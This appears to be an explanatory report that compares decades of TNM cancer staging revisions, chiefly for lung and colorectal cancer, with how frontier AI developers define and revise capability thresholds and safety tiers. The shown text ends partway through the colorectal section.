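# What Cancer Staging Revisions Teach About Maintaining AI Capability Thresholds

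## How cancer stages and AI capability thresholds work

Doctors stage cancer by sorting patients into a few groups according to how far a tumour has spread. Most hospitals use the TNM classification, an international scheme that rates the primary tumour (T), the nearby lymph nodes (N) and distant spread, or metastasis (M). Doctors then combine the three ratings into an overall stage group, usually I, II, III or IV. The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) maintains the scheme together with the Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), and they have revised it many times as scans, treatments and knowledge of the disease changed.

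Companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, also work with a few categories, which they define with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model needs stricter safeguards. A typical one is the ability to help a person with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. Companies wrote the first thresholds in 2023 and have already begun to rewrite them.

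Cancer stages are much easier to check against outcomes than AI capability thresholds. A stage describes a patient and predicts an outcome, which doctors can observe within some years. If stage II patients turn out to live no longer than stage III patients, a committee can see this in the survival data and move the boundary. A capability threshold triggers duties for a company and concerns harms that have mostly not occurred, so nobody can compare outcomes for models above and below it.

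### Staging one patient

The definitions differ from organ to organ, but most follow a common pattern. In the American Joint Committee on Cancer's *Stage* (2018), a set of teaching slides, T runs from T1 to T4 as the tumor's size or local extent increases, N runs from N0 (no affected nodes) to N3, and M is either M0 or M1. An X, as in NX, means doctors could not assess that category.

Suppose a CT scan shows a solid lump in a 62-year-old woman's right lung, and a biopsy confirms cancer. Her doctors use the ninth edition of the lung cancer staging rules, in force since January 2025. *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* (Argentieri, Valsecchi and colleagues, 2025) explains these rules for radiologists.

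They begin with T. The radiologist measures the solid part of the tumour at its widest on thin CT slices, leaving out any hazy margin, and gets 2.5 cm. A lung tumour of up to 1 cm is T1a, up to 2 cm T1b, up to 3 cm T1c, up to 4 cm T2a, up to 5 cm T2b and up to 7 cm T3; anything larger is T4. At 2.5 cm, hers is T1c. The sizes at which the category changes are called cutpoints. A small tumour is still T3 if it has grown into the chest wall and T4 if it has reached the diaphragm, but hers has done neither.

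Her doctors next check the lymph nodes. A PET-CT scan, which shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, lights up one node at the root of the right lung. These scans can be wrong. Argentieri and colleagues cite pooled figures in which PET-CT detected 85% of nodal disease and correctly cleared 90% of cases without it, compared with 61% and 79% for CT alone. Her doctors therefore take a needle sample from the node, and it contains cancer cells. This makes the cancer N1, the category for affected nodes inside the same lung or at its root. Affected nodes in the middle of the chest on the same side would have made it N2, and nodes on the opposite side N3.

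The scans show no deposits elsewhere, so the M category is M0. Her doctor looks up T1c N1 M0 in the table of stage groups and finds stage IIA.

The same tumour in the same patient was stage IIB under the eighth edition. If the cancer had instead reached a single group of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, she would have been stage IIIA under the eighth edition and would be stage IIB now. Her disease and prognosis are the same under either edition.

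This is her clinical stage, which rests on what doctors know before treatment. If surgeons remove the tumour before any other treatment, the pathologist's findings go into a separate pathological stage. The stage at diagnosis stays in the record whatever happens afterwards, or "sticks", as the American Joint Committee on Cancer puts it. The committee teaches this with the example of a man whose rectal cancer is T3 N1a M0, stage IIIB. Radiation and chemotherapy shrink the tumour, and after surgery his doctors write ypT2 N0 M0, where the y marks a finding made after treatment. Five years later the cancer returns in his pelvis and they write rT4 N0 M0, with r for recurrence, but he remains a stage IIIB patient.

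### What stages are for

UICC's *TNM Classification of Malignant Tumours* lists several purposes for the scheme: planning treatment, indicating prognosis, evaluating results, exchanging information between treatment centres, and supporting research and cancer control, including through registries. These purposes conflict when someone proposes a change.

The plainest use of stage groups is prognosis, since each group should contain patients who fare about equally well. The AJCC's slides on breast cancer state that the stage group "does not directly drive treatment", but in practice it comes close to doing so. *From TNM 8 to TNM 9* (Constantinescu, Căprariu and colleagues, 2025) describes how surgeons may operate on stage IIIA lung cancer as part of a combined treatment, while doctors often consider IIIB unsuitable for surgery and use chemotherapy and radiation instead. The ninth edition moved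 some tumours from IIIB to IIIA, which made surgery an option for some patients at the study's hospital in Timișoara, Romania.

Clinical trials often include, exclude or subdivide patients by stage, according to the Kentucky Cancer Registry's *AJCC Staging Of Cancer*. Registries, which record every cancer in a population, use stage on a larger scale. If a screening programme works, the share of stage I cancers should rise and the share of stage IV cancers should fall. Health planners also use the mix of stages to estimate how much drug treatment and palliative care a region will need, and researchers compare survival between countries stage by stage.

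Cancer registries need staging categories to stay the same for decades, while doctors choosing drugs want them to reflect the latest research. *The Eighth Edition AJCC Cancer Staging Manual* (2017), a commentary introducing that edition, acknowledges that some cancer experts doubt the value of a TNM-based approach for individual patients, though many see its main role as describing cancer across populations.

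### Who sets the rules, and when

Pierre Denoix, a surgeon at the Institut Gustave-Roussy in France, developed the TNM idea between 1943 and 1952. The UICC then set up a committee chaired by Denoix and published the first pocketbook of rules in 1968, according to its *TNM History, Evolution and Milestones* (2025). In 1959, the US colleges of surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and physicians formed a separate joint committee with the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute. This committee became the AJCC in 1980. The AJCC and UICC published separate definitions until they unified them in 1987.

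The UICC states that expert consensus is still the main method of deciding changes. To bring in more evidence, it has added a standard review of every proposal, monitoring of new literature, and specialist panels for each type of cancer. The AJCC drew on about 450 volunteers for its eighth edition, and its stated policy was to add biological factors only where the evidence was strong.

The partnership has loosened somewhat since. *Temporal Associations Between Thyroid Cancer Epidemiological Trends and Classification Revisions* (Trovato, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2026) traces a split to the eighth editions, in which the UICC kept to anatomy so that hospitals without costly laboratory tests could still stage patients, while the AJCC added tumour grade, receptor status and genetic profiles. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the UICC's own history lists tumour grade for prostate cancer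 and age for thyroid cancer among the factors already in its scheme. The Royal College of Pathologists' *Recommendation for the Working Group on Cancer Services* (2025) calls the remaining differences minor and generally prefers the UICC version where they arise, in line with the rest of Europe.

The dates below come from the UICC's history and, for the American manuals, from the American College of Surgeons' *Cancer Staging System Products* and the AJCC's slides.

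| Edition | UICC published | AJCC published | AJCC in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1968 | 1977 | 1978 |
| 2nd | 1974 | 1983 | 1984 |
| 3rd | 1982 | 1988 | 1989 |
| 4th | 1987 | 1992 | 1993 |
| 5th | 1997 | 1997 | 1998 |
| 6th | 2002 | 2002 | 2003 |
| 7th | 2009 | 2009 | 2010 |
| 8th | 2016 | 2016 | 2018 |
| 9th | 2025 | one cancer at a time | varies by cancer |

The AJCC and UICC edition numbers match only from 1997 onwards, so a "fourth edition" in an older paper could mean either body's book. The AJCC left at least a few months between publishing an edition and putting it into use. For the eighth edition the gap was fifteen months, as it appeared in October 2016 and applied to patients diagnosed from January 2018. The AJCC has since stopped publishing whole-manual editions and replaces the eighth edition's chapters year by year under the name Version 9. The UICC still publishes a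 complete book, and UICC's *Publications and resources* recommends the ninth edition from 1 January 2026.

### Capability thresholds and tiers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines capability thresholds as reference levels of ability at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm, compared with the tools that person already has. A model that only repeats what a search engine would turn up therefore does not cross a threshold, even if its answers look alarming.

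For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and then use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapon, and a model crosses it if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

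A tier is the band between two such thresholds, together with the safeguards that go with it. To place a hypothetical model in a tier, a company might first measure how much better people plan the synthesis of a dangerous agent with the model than with an internet search alone. Specialists would then judge whether the improvement is large enough to count as significant help. If they find that it is, and that the model falls short of the higher threshold, the model belongs in the tier between the two. In that tier, Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous requests, grants exemptions to trusted users, continually searches for ways around the filters, and uses security controls to protect the model's files from theft.

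The weak point in that sequence is the word "significant". Two radiologists may differ by a millimetre, but they agree on what they are measuring. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reviews complaints that developers define their levels so loosely that observers could reasonably disagree about whether a model has reached one. The example is "meaningfully improved assistance" in an OpenAI policy. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, also point out that an evaluation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because the model might do more with better prompting.

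Some researchers would prefer to set limits on risk directly rather than on capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a possible limit under which the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They regard this approach as more principled, but it requires estimating that chance, and Caputo and colleagues warn that for some AI risks the error bars are unacceptably large. Capability is a stand-in for risk that developers can test today.

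Developers mostly write their own thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define levels at which risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds some provision for updates in the policies of twelve developers. Pistillo nonetheless reports the criticism that such policies lack clear mechanisms for regular updates. Both can be true, since a developer can promise to revise its policy from time to time without setting a calendar, appointing a committee or creating a standard form for proposals.

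Lawmakers have set some legal cutoffs too, generally on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like this measure because they can know it before training begins. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts widely agree compute should not be the only test of unacceptable risk.

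### Where the comparison comes from

AI developers took the idea of tiers from outside medicine. When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in September 2023, it modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, describes those levels as sets of protective measures for workers, the public and the environment. Laboratories choose a level by assessing the risks of each experimental protocol. This is a good pattern for AI safeguards. It helps less with a boundary that many people must apply consistently to thousands of cases and later move while keeping old and new cases comparable.

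The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has likened AI tiers to the five-tier US classification of drugs, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* draws on nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Cancer staging does not seem to have been used in this literature, so the comparison is this report's own argument and has no established authority. Staging is a useful comparison because it has a few ordered groups, cutpoints on continuous measures, and half a century of dated revisions that researchers have studied closely, including the ones that went badly.

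Four questions apply to every case that follows, five from staging and three from AI.

- Who decided? It may have been a committee of volunteers, a company's executives or a legislature, and some of those had a stake in the answer.
- On what evidence? Staging committees can consult the survival of patients in large databases. AI developers have test results, expert judgement and scenarios.
- Who resisted? Objectors sometimes refused to adopt a change, and sometimes published data against it.
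- What happened to the old records? A registry that switched editions on time holds a T1 N1 M0 lung cancer from 2024 as stage IIB and an identical one from 2025 as stage IIA. A developer that rewrites a threshold faces the same trouble with every model it has already judged against the old wording.

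## Lung cancer: how the evidence for a stage boundary is built

The woman in the worked example has a 2.5 cm tumour, which falls between the cutpoints at 2 cm and 3 cm. The 3 cm cutpoint dates from the 1970s and is based on data from about 2,000 North American patients. The 2 cm cutpoint dates from 2009 and is based on a database of more than 80,000 patients in 20 countries.

### From one hospital's files to an international database

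The UICC's first lung cancer rules, in the 1960s, based T on how far the tumour had spread through the lung and beyond it, not on its size. In 1973 Clifton Mountain, a surgeon at the M.D. Anderson cancer hospital in Houston, and two colleagues used data from 2,155 patients to propose the 3 cm cutpoint and the first stage groups. The history chapter in IASLC's *Staging Manual in Thoracic Oncology* (2016) shows how limited this evidence was. The new categories allowed 18 combinations of T, N and M. Four had too few patients to analyse, and seven more had fewer than 100, including one with 24. Mountain's team published survival curves but did not validate any individual criterion.

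Mountain's database grew to 3,753 patients by 1986 and 5,319 by 1997. Rami-Porta (2024), in *The TNM classification of lung cancer*, credits it with informing every edition from the second to the sixth, though the sixth changed nothing for lung cancer. All the patients were North American and most had had surgery, yet doctors in places like Seoul and Madrid also applied the resulting rules to inoperable patients.

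In October 1996 the British surgeon Peter Goldstraw held a workshop in London for the International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer (IASLC), a professional society. The participants agreed that future revisions needed data on patients from many countries and with every kind of treatment. The IASLC set up a staging committee, and Cancer Research And Biostatistics (CRAB), a non-profit group in Seattle, took charge of storing and analysing the data.

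| Edition | Patients submitted | Patients analysed | Sources | Years of diagnosis | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | no separate count | 5,319 | mainly one US hospital's database | before 1997 | North America only |
| 7th | 100,869 | 81,495 | 45 in 20 countries | 1990–2000 | Europe, North America, Asia, Australia |
| 8th | 94,708 | 77,156 | 35 in 16 countries | 1999–2010 | 44% Asian, mostly from Japan |
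| 9th | 124,581 | 87,043 | 75 in 25 countries | 2011–2019 | 51% Asian |

The Asian shares and the ninth edition's submitted total come from *Caucasian validation of downstaging from IIB to IIA in T1N1M0 patients*, which checked one ninth-edition change against US data. For the seventh edition, Chansky, Sculier and colleagues (2010) report in a Chinese-language paper on surgical patients that, in a subset of 9,137 people, 53% came from Europe, 20% from North America, 15% from Australia and 12% from Asia.

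The number of usable patients falls quickly once an analysis needs particular details. The statisticians first exclude patients with missing data on stage, treatment or follow-up. This left 77,156 patients for the eighth edition, but only 33,115 of them could help to place a size boundary, because they had a known tumour size, enough other T information and no metastases.

### Finding a cutpoint

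Rami-Porta, Bolejack and colleagues (2015), in *The IASLC Lung Cancer Staging Project*, looked for tumor size boundaries with a "running log-rank" statistic, which repeats the same survival comparison at each candidate size.

1. Choose a candidate, say 2 cm, and split the patients into those with tumours up to 2 cm and those with larger ones.
2. Go through the deaths in order of time. At each death, work out how many deaths the larger-tumour group should have had if size made no difference. If 100 patients remain under observation, 40 of them in that group, and one patient dies, the expected number is 0.4.
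3. Add up the observed deaths (O) and expected deaths (E) in that group over the whole follow-up. The log-rank statistic is (O − E)² / V, where V is the variance that chance alone would produce. A larger value means a clearer difference in survival.
4. Repeat for the next candidate size, and so on up the range. The size with the highest value is the best cutpoint in that dataset.
5. Search again on either side of it for further boundaries.

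The team then put the T categories through a Cox regression, which compares death rates while adjusting for other factors such as age.

Stage groups need a further step, because each combines T with N. In *The IASLC Lung Cancer Staging Project*, Goldstraw, Chansky and colleagues (2015) ran an algorithm that tried every possible split on T or N, kept the one with the strongest log-rank result, and repeated the search within each resulting group. This produced a tree with 13 end branches, ordered by risk. The committee merged neighbouring branches into several candidate schemes and chose one by consensus, weighing the statistics against usefulness in the clinic.

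### Why the best cutpoint flatters itself

Suppose tumour size had no effect on survival. A single cutpoint, fixed in advance, would still pass the usual 5% significance test one time in twenty. A researcher who tried ten cutpoints and kept the best would get a significant result about 40% of the time if the tests were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Neighbouring cutpoints divide the patients in nearly the same way, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

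Tumor size does matter for survival in lung cancer, so the more likely error is overstating the survival gap at the chosen cutpoint. The cutpoint with the strongest result stands out partly because of a real difference and partly because a few patients in this set with tumors just above that size happened to die early. In a new set of patients, the gap will usually be smaller, and the strongest result may occur at a different size.

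Almost any cutpoint will also pass in a very large dataset. In the eighth-edition tree, death rates for patients with no affected nodes, relative to those with the smallest tumours, were 1.00, 1.55, 2.07, 2.83, 3.89 and 5.08 from T1a to T3. The risk climbs steadily with no obvious step, and a boundary at 2.5 cm would probably have passed too.

Goldstraw and colleagues used a method called the bootstrap to correct for having searched for the best split. A computer draws many new samples from the same patients, at random and with repeats, and finds the best split in each. It can then estimate how much better a split looks in the sample that produced it than elsewhere, and discount the original result accordingly.

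They also held back a random third of the patients (12,931) for internal validation. In this group, every stage had a significantly higher death rate than the one below it, except clinical stage IIA. Its death rate was 1.35 times that of IB, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18), perhaps because the group included only 183 stage IIA patients.

Held-back patients come from the same hospitals as the rest of the sample, so they share its biases. External validation uses patients from elsewhere. For the seventh edition, the IASLC had a good outside source in SEER, the US government's cancer registry programme. Chansky and colleagues, for example, built risk groups from stage, age and sex, then tested them on 9,221 SEER patients, where every group differed from its neighbour.

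This was harder for the eighth edition, because SEER's records lacked some of the details that the new rules needed, such as whether a tumour had invaded the diaphragm. Goldstraw and colleagues instead compared survival in the two databases under the seventh-edition stages. IASLC patients had a death rate 27% lower than SEER patients. Most of that gap came from surgery, which 87% of the IASLC patients and 31% of the SEER patients had received. After adjustment, the gap fell to 9%. This gave some assurance that the two groups of patients were comparable, but it could not test the new boundaries. Chansky, Detterbeck and colleagues published an external validation of the new stage groups, *The IASLC Lung Cancer Staging Project*, in July 2017, six months after the UICC's start date for the edition.

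### What changed in the seventh, eighth and ninth editions

Until 2009 the only size boundary was at 3 cm. The seventh edition added boundaries at 2, 5 and 7 cm, and the eighth added 1 and 4 cm.

| Tumour size | 6th edition | 7th edition | 8th and 9th editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 cm | T1 | T1a | T1a |
| over 1 to 2 cm | T1 | T1a | T1b |
| over 2 to 3 cm | T1 | T1b | T1c |
| over 3 to 4 cm | T2 | T2a | T2a |
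| over 4 to 5 cm | T2 | T2a | T2b |
| over 5 to 7 cm | T2 | T2b | T3 |
| over 7 cm | T2 | T3 | T4 |

The smaller steps do separate patients with different prospects. Under the seventh edition, 82% of patients in clinical stage IA were alive after five years. The eighth edition divided them into three groups with five-year survival of 92%, 83% and 77%. Across all patients, though, the new stages accounted for differences in survival only slightly better. Goldstraw and colleagues' model for clinical stage, which also included age, sex and cell type, explained 67.5% of the variation in survival with the old stages and 68.3% with the new ones.

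The eighth edition was the first to include instructions for measuring a tumour, according to *Future Perspectives on the TNM Staging for Lung Cancer* (Rami-Porta, 2021). The committee had therefore set boundaries one centimetre apart using sizes that hospitals had recorded without a common method.

The ninth edition left T unchanged and split one N and one M category. It split N2 into N2a, for cancer in one group of lymph nodes (a "station") in the middle of the chest, and N2b, for cancer in several. It split M1c, the category for several metastases outside the chest, into M1c1 when they are all in one organ system and M1c2 when they are in more than one. A Portuguese team checking the eighth-edition proposals had already found better survival when the metastases were all in one organ.

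These divisions moved some patients to a different stage group. T1 N2a cancers moved out of stage III, where N2 disease had always been. T3 N2a moved down from IIIB to IIIA, and T2 N2b moved up from IIIA to IIIB.

T1 N1 cancers, like the one in the worked example, were stage IIA in the seventh edition, IIB in the eighth and IIA again in the ninth. The eighth-edition tree had all N1 tumours up to 5 cm on one branch, with a death rate 5.09 times that of the lowest-risk group. The figure for T3 N0 was 5.08, and the committee put both groups in IIB. T1 tumours made up only about a third of the N1 branch, which may have hidden their better survival.

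### From proposal to rule

The IASLC proposes changes, and the UICC and AJCC decide whether to adopt them. For the eighth edition, the IASLC called for data in 2009, and its committee met in Sydney in October 2013 to settle its recommendations. The papers began to appear in 2015. The UICC and AJCC accepted the proposals, and both published manuals in 2016. The UICC set January 2017 as the start date, but The Cancer Letter's *The importance of staging lung cancer consistently and correctly worldwide* (2018) reports that the United States and most other countries waited until January 2018.

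Giroux, Van Schil and colleagues (2018), in *The IASLC Lung Cancer Staging Project*, set out a plan to collect cases for the ninth edition until 2019, follow the patients until 2021, analyse the data in 2022, and submit proposals in time for publication in 2024. The IASLC announced the changes at its 2023 world conference. Rami-Porta, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer Lung Cancer Staging Project*, published the stage groups in July 2024. The rules took effect in January 2025, in the United States as one of the AJCC's single-cancer versions.

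The UICC and AJCC have adopted the IASLC's recommendations each time, so much of the scrutiny probably happens inside the IASLC. Its committee had about 50 members for the eighth edition, including surgeons, other cancer specialists and eight people from CRAB. Specialists can be invited, be recommended or volunteer, and the IASLC's president and board must approve them. One reason for inviting specialists is that they can contribute patients from their own hospitals. By 2018 the members included James Brierley of Toronto, an editor of the UICC's rulebook. Committee members plan, analyse and write the papers that recommend changes. The IASLC owns the combined database, although each hospital keeps the rights to its own data.

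The IASLC pays for the project, partly with unrestricted grants from drug companies. Eli Lilly, which sells lung cancer drugs, supported the first two rounds. Chansky and colleagues state that Lilly took no part in the analysis or the proposals for the seventh edition, and they also list a grant from an AJCC fund. Hospitals contribute patient data voluntarily. The ninth-edition form has 474 fields, and the baseline part takes one to two hours per patient.

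### Changes the committee turned down

The N2 division could have come much earlier. Analyses for both the seventh and eighth editions found that survival fell as more nodes were affected. In the eighth-edition data, five-year survival after complete surgery was 54% for patients with one affected N2 station and no N1 disease, and 39% for those with several affected N2 stations. These figures came from nodes that surgeons had removed and pathologists had examined. When the committee tried the same categories on clinical stage, which relies mainly on scans and needle samples, the differences disappeared. Rami-Porta gives this as the main reason the committee rejected the division. *Validation of IASLC 9th edition TNM classification for lung cancer*, a single-hospital study, gives another reason, that the nodal data came mostly from Japan. The ninth-edition database was broader, and in it the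 survival differences held for both clinical and pathological stage.

Other candidates had statistical support but seemed likely to bring little practical benefit. Rami-Porta thinks more data would probably justify even narrower size bands, but calls them "impractical". Chansky and colleagues found that cell type improved their predictions for surgical patients by a statistically significant amount, but it raised the share of variation explained only from 21.8% to 22.6%, and they left cell type out of their risk groups. Tumours that break through the lung's outer lining have a worse prognosis than those that only enter it, yet the eighth edition kept both in T2.

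The committee sometimes kept a boundary even though survival alone hardly supported it. Patients in stages IIIC and IVA have similar five-year survival (13% and 10%), but doctors treat them differently, so the committee kept the stages separate.

### What the data still lack

Regional coverage remains uneven. Japan alone supplied 41% of the eighth-edition patients, which partly explains why the share who had surgery rose from 53% in the previous database to 85%. The IASLC's list of contributors to that edition includes no hospital in Africa or India. Goldstraw and colleagues adjusted their analysis for the type of database, but this cannot make up for the lack of data from countries that contributed no patients. The growing Asian share in the ninth edition prompted the check against US data mentioned above.

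Most of the records were created for other purposes. Only about 6% of the eighth-edition cases followed the project's own data definitions, and the decision to separate single from multiple distant metastases depended on those cases. The stage-group analysis had about 200 patients with a single distant metastasis, out of a database of 94,708. The share of patients entered directly through the project's online system has since grown to about a quarter in the ninth edition.

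Treatment also changes faster than the staging editions. The eighth edition applied to American patients until the end of 2024, but its evidence came from people diagnosed between 1999 and 2010. On advice from its statisticians and epidemiologists, the committee kept the eighth-edition patients separate from the older ones, and survival at each stage was better in the newer group. Better drugs and surgery may explain some of the improvement, and so may stage migration, in which better scans move patients between groups and raise each group's survival without anyone living longer. Rami-Porta notes that drugs aimed at particular mutations have since changed the outlook for stage IV patients. The ninth-edition database holds molecular data for 9,931 patients, which the IASLC is analysing with the tenth edition in mind.

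Goldstraw and colleagues concede that each round of new categories makes old databases harder to compare with new ones. They advise hospitals to record raw measurements, above all the tumour's size, as well as the category. A registry can restage a patient under any later edition if it recorded "2.5 cm" rather than only "T1".

A boundary deserves trust when its proposers found it in data representative of the people it will classify, and when it also holds in cases they didn't use to choose it. Even then, it should become a new category only if the people who use it can apply it reliably and have a practical reason to treat people on each side differently.

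## Colorectal cancer: when countries declined a new edition

Pathologists in the United Kingdom staged bowel cancer by the fifth-edition rules of 1997 until the end of 2017, although the UICC and AJCC had replaced those rules three times by then. The dispute was mostly about tumour deposits, separate nodules of cancer in the fat around the bowel. *Tumor deposits in colorectal cancer* (Ueno, Nagtegaal and colleagues, 2023) reports that about one patient in five has them and that these patients survive less well.

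A deposit may be a lymph node that cancer has completely destroyed, or a place where cancer has broken out of a vein or spread along a nerve. These can look similar under the microscope. The difference matters because cancer in a nearby lymph node makes a patient stage III, while a tumour that has grown through the bowel's muscle wall without reaching a node is stage II. Stage III patients who are fit enough usually get chemotherapy after surgery.

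### One specimen under five editions

Suppose a surgeon removes part of a man's colon. The pathologist finds that the tumour has grown through the muscle into the fat, which makes it T3, and finds no cancer in the 15 lymph nodes examined. The fat also contains a 5 mm nodule of cancer with a ragged outline and no lymph node tissue. A special stain shows a fragment of vein wall at one edge of the nodule, but most of the cancer lies in the fat beyond it.

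| Edition | How the pathologist classifies the nodule | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th (1997) | By size: 3 mm or more counts as a lymph node, anything smaller as part of the main tumour | T3 N1 | III |
| 6th (2002) | By outline: smooth and rounded counts as a lymph node, irregular as venous invasion | T3 N0 | II |
| 7th (2009) | As a tumour deposit if no lymph node tissue remains; if all the nodes are clear, this gives the new category N1c | T3 N1c | III |
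| 8th (2016) | As in the 7th, unless a vessel or nerve is visible, which makes it vessel or nerve invasion | T3 N0 | II |
| 9th (2025) | As a deposit even if it contains a vessel or nerve, provided the cancer has clearly grown out into the fat | T3 N1c | III |

His doctors might offer chemotherapy even at stage II, since venous invasion is a known risk factor, but he would be ineligible for a trial for stage III patients. The editions also classified smaller nodules differently. If his nodule had been 2 mm with no vein in it, he would have been stage II under the fifth edition and stage III under the seventh.

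### The critics' case

In 2010, Quirke, Cuvelier and colleagues, a group of 14 mostly European specialists, complained in *Evidence-based medicine* that the staging committees introduced, without evidence, changes that had a major impact on treatment. They wanted new editions of TNM to respond to established findings rather than try out hypotheses.

The T4 category gave them a second example. It covers tumours that break through the serosa, the bowel's thin outer lining, and tumours that grow directly into another organ. Older guidelines called organ invasion T4a and a breach of the serosa T4b, which implied that the breach was worse. *Assessment of Serosal Invasion* (Stewart, Hillery and colleagues, 2011) found that this order seemed to rest on unpublished data, in which the difference in outcome was not statistically significant. The seventh edition reversed the two letters, at first without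 explanation. The reason given later was a study, at that point available only as an abstract, that showed outcomes 10–20% worse for organ invasion.

The full results covered more than 130,000 patients with colon cancer and 35,000 with rectal cancer from the American SEER registries. Stewart and colleagues still had doubts, because a large database does not correct for hospitals recording a feature badly. The SEER records showed a breach of the serosa, without organ invasion, in only 7.8% of colon cancers. The Royal College of Pathologists expects its members to find serosal invasion in at least 20%, and one centre that looked carefully found it in 59%. In Stewart's own department, 260 patients with T4 tumours had very similar survival whether the tumour had breached the serosa or invaded another organ, but the group was too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points.

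The reversal also meant that registries could not convert old records by swapping T4a and T4b. Stewart and colleagues imagine ten T4 tumours: six breach only the serosa, three reach another organ through the serosa, and one reaches another organ where the bowel has no serosa. The older rules classify one as T4a and nine as T4b, while the seventh edition classifies six as T4a and four as T4b. Swapping the letters would mislabel the three tumours that reach another organ through the serosa, because they are T4b under both systems.

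### Do pathologists agree?

To find out whether doctors can apply a category consistently, researchers give several pathologists the same slides and compare their answers. They usually report kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If pathologists agree on 73.5% of nodules and would have agreed on about 57% by chance, κ is 0.38.

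In *Lymph nodes, tumor deposits, and TNM* (2011), Nagtegaal, Tot and Jayne reviewed slides from 455 patients in a British surgical trial and 505 in a Swedish population series, and classified every deposit under the fifth, sixth and seventh editions. Agreement was best under the fifth. *Interobserver variation in the classification of tumor deposits in rectal cancer* (Brouwer, Lord and colleagues, 2021) reports the agreement as 0.84 for the fifth edition's 3 mm rule and 0.21 for the sixth edition's outline rule. The difference is not surprising, since measuring a nodule takes much less judgement than deciding whether its edge is smooth.

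Each change of edition moved 33% to 64% of patients with deposits to a different stage. If a fifth of all colorectal cancer patients have deposits, that is roughly 7 to 13 in every 100.

For the seventh edition, Brouwer and colleagues cite an agreement score (κ) of 0.48 from Rock, Washington and colleagues (2014), in *Debating Deposits*. That study used difficult nodules, so everyday agreement may have been better. Brouwer and colleagues then tested the eighth edition on nodules picked by a researcher who was not a pathologist and did not look for hard ones. Eight bowel specialists from eight institutions, with a median of 18 years' experience, classified 50 of these nodules, all from patients who had no treatment before surgery, as lymph node, deposit, vein invasion or nerve invasion. κ was 0.27, and all eight agreed on only three nodules. When the researchers reduced the choice to lymph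 node or not, κ rose to 0.38.

The wording caused part of the trouble. Some of the eight took it literally and refused to call anything a deposit if they could see a vein or nerve in it. Others applied the exception only when the cancer lay entirely inside a vein or nerve. The participants also saw only one digital slide of each nodule and could not order extra stains, which might have helped.

These kappas can't be strictly ranked, because they come from different slides and pathologists, and choosing among four categories is harder than choosing between two. The comparison between the fifth and sixth editions is the firmest, since it used the same patients. Agreement alone is also not enough, because pathologists could agree perfectly on a measurement that predicts nothing, and Brouwer and colleagues call the size and shape criteria arbitrary. Nagtegaal and colleagues therefore also checked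 survival, and found that the fifth edition predicted it better than the sixth. The seventh did best, but only when they counted every deposit as a lymph node, whatever its size or outline.

### Who kept the fifth edition, and for how long

The British decision came from the Royal College of Pathologists, whose reporting rules feed the national cancer data. Loughrey, Quirke and Shepherd (2014), in *Dataset for colorectal cancer histopathology reports*, told pathologists to stay with the fifth edition. They wrote that the later changes were "not reliably evidence-based", that pathologists could not apply them reproducibly and, "most importantly", that the changes destabilised historical data. Teams that wanted the seventh edition could report it alongside the fifth, with each clearly labelled, and the college promised to reconsider when the eighth appeared.

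Some of the people who objected to the new edition also helped decide whether to adopt it. Quirke led the 2010 commentary and co-wrote the British rules, and Nagtegaal signed the commentary and led the study that compared the editions. The evidence from the slides can be judged on its own merits, but an independent panel would have made the decision easier to defend.

The college kept its promise when Loughrey, Quirke and Shepherd (2017), in *Dataset for histopathological reporting of colorectal cancer*, moved the country to the eighth edition for reports from 1 January 2018, fifteen years after the sixth had appeared. They cited a systematic review and meta-analysis that had found convincing evidence that deposits worsen a patient's outlook, but they still thought the new definition "suboptimal". Where a trial had begun under the fifth edition, pathologists could report both stages, and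 they had to state which edition they had used.

The Netherlands also kept the fifth edition's definition of an affected lymph node in its 2014 guideline, twelve years after the sixth edition replaced it. Corrie Marijnen, the Leiden professor who chaired the working group, told a conference that dropping the 3 mm rule in the sixth edition had made the classification less predictive, according to oncologie.nu's *Colorectaal carcinoom wat is nieuw in de richtlijn*. She also advised pathologists to record any deposits separately. Richtlijnendatabase's *Richtlijn Colorectaal Carcinoom 2014* (2014) kept the older T4 order as well, so T4a that year meant invasion of another organ in a Dutch report and a breach of the serosa in an American one.

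### The reply, and the cost of the split

Seven people closely involved in the staging rules replied to the 2010 commentary (Sobin, Compton and colleagues, 2010). They reused its title and added the question "Is a radical overhaul really needed?" Three of the seven, Leonard Gunderson, Milburn Jessup and Frederick Greene, had also co-written the SEER research behind the T4 reversal.

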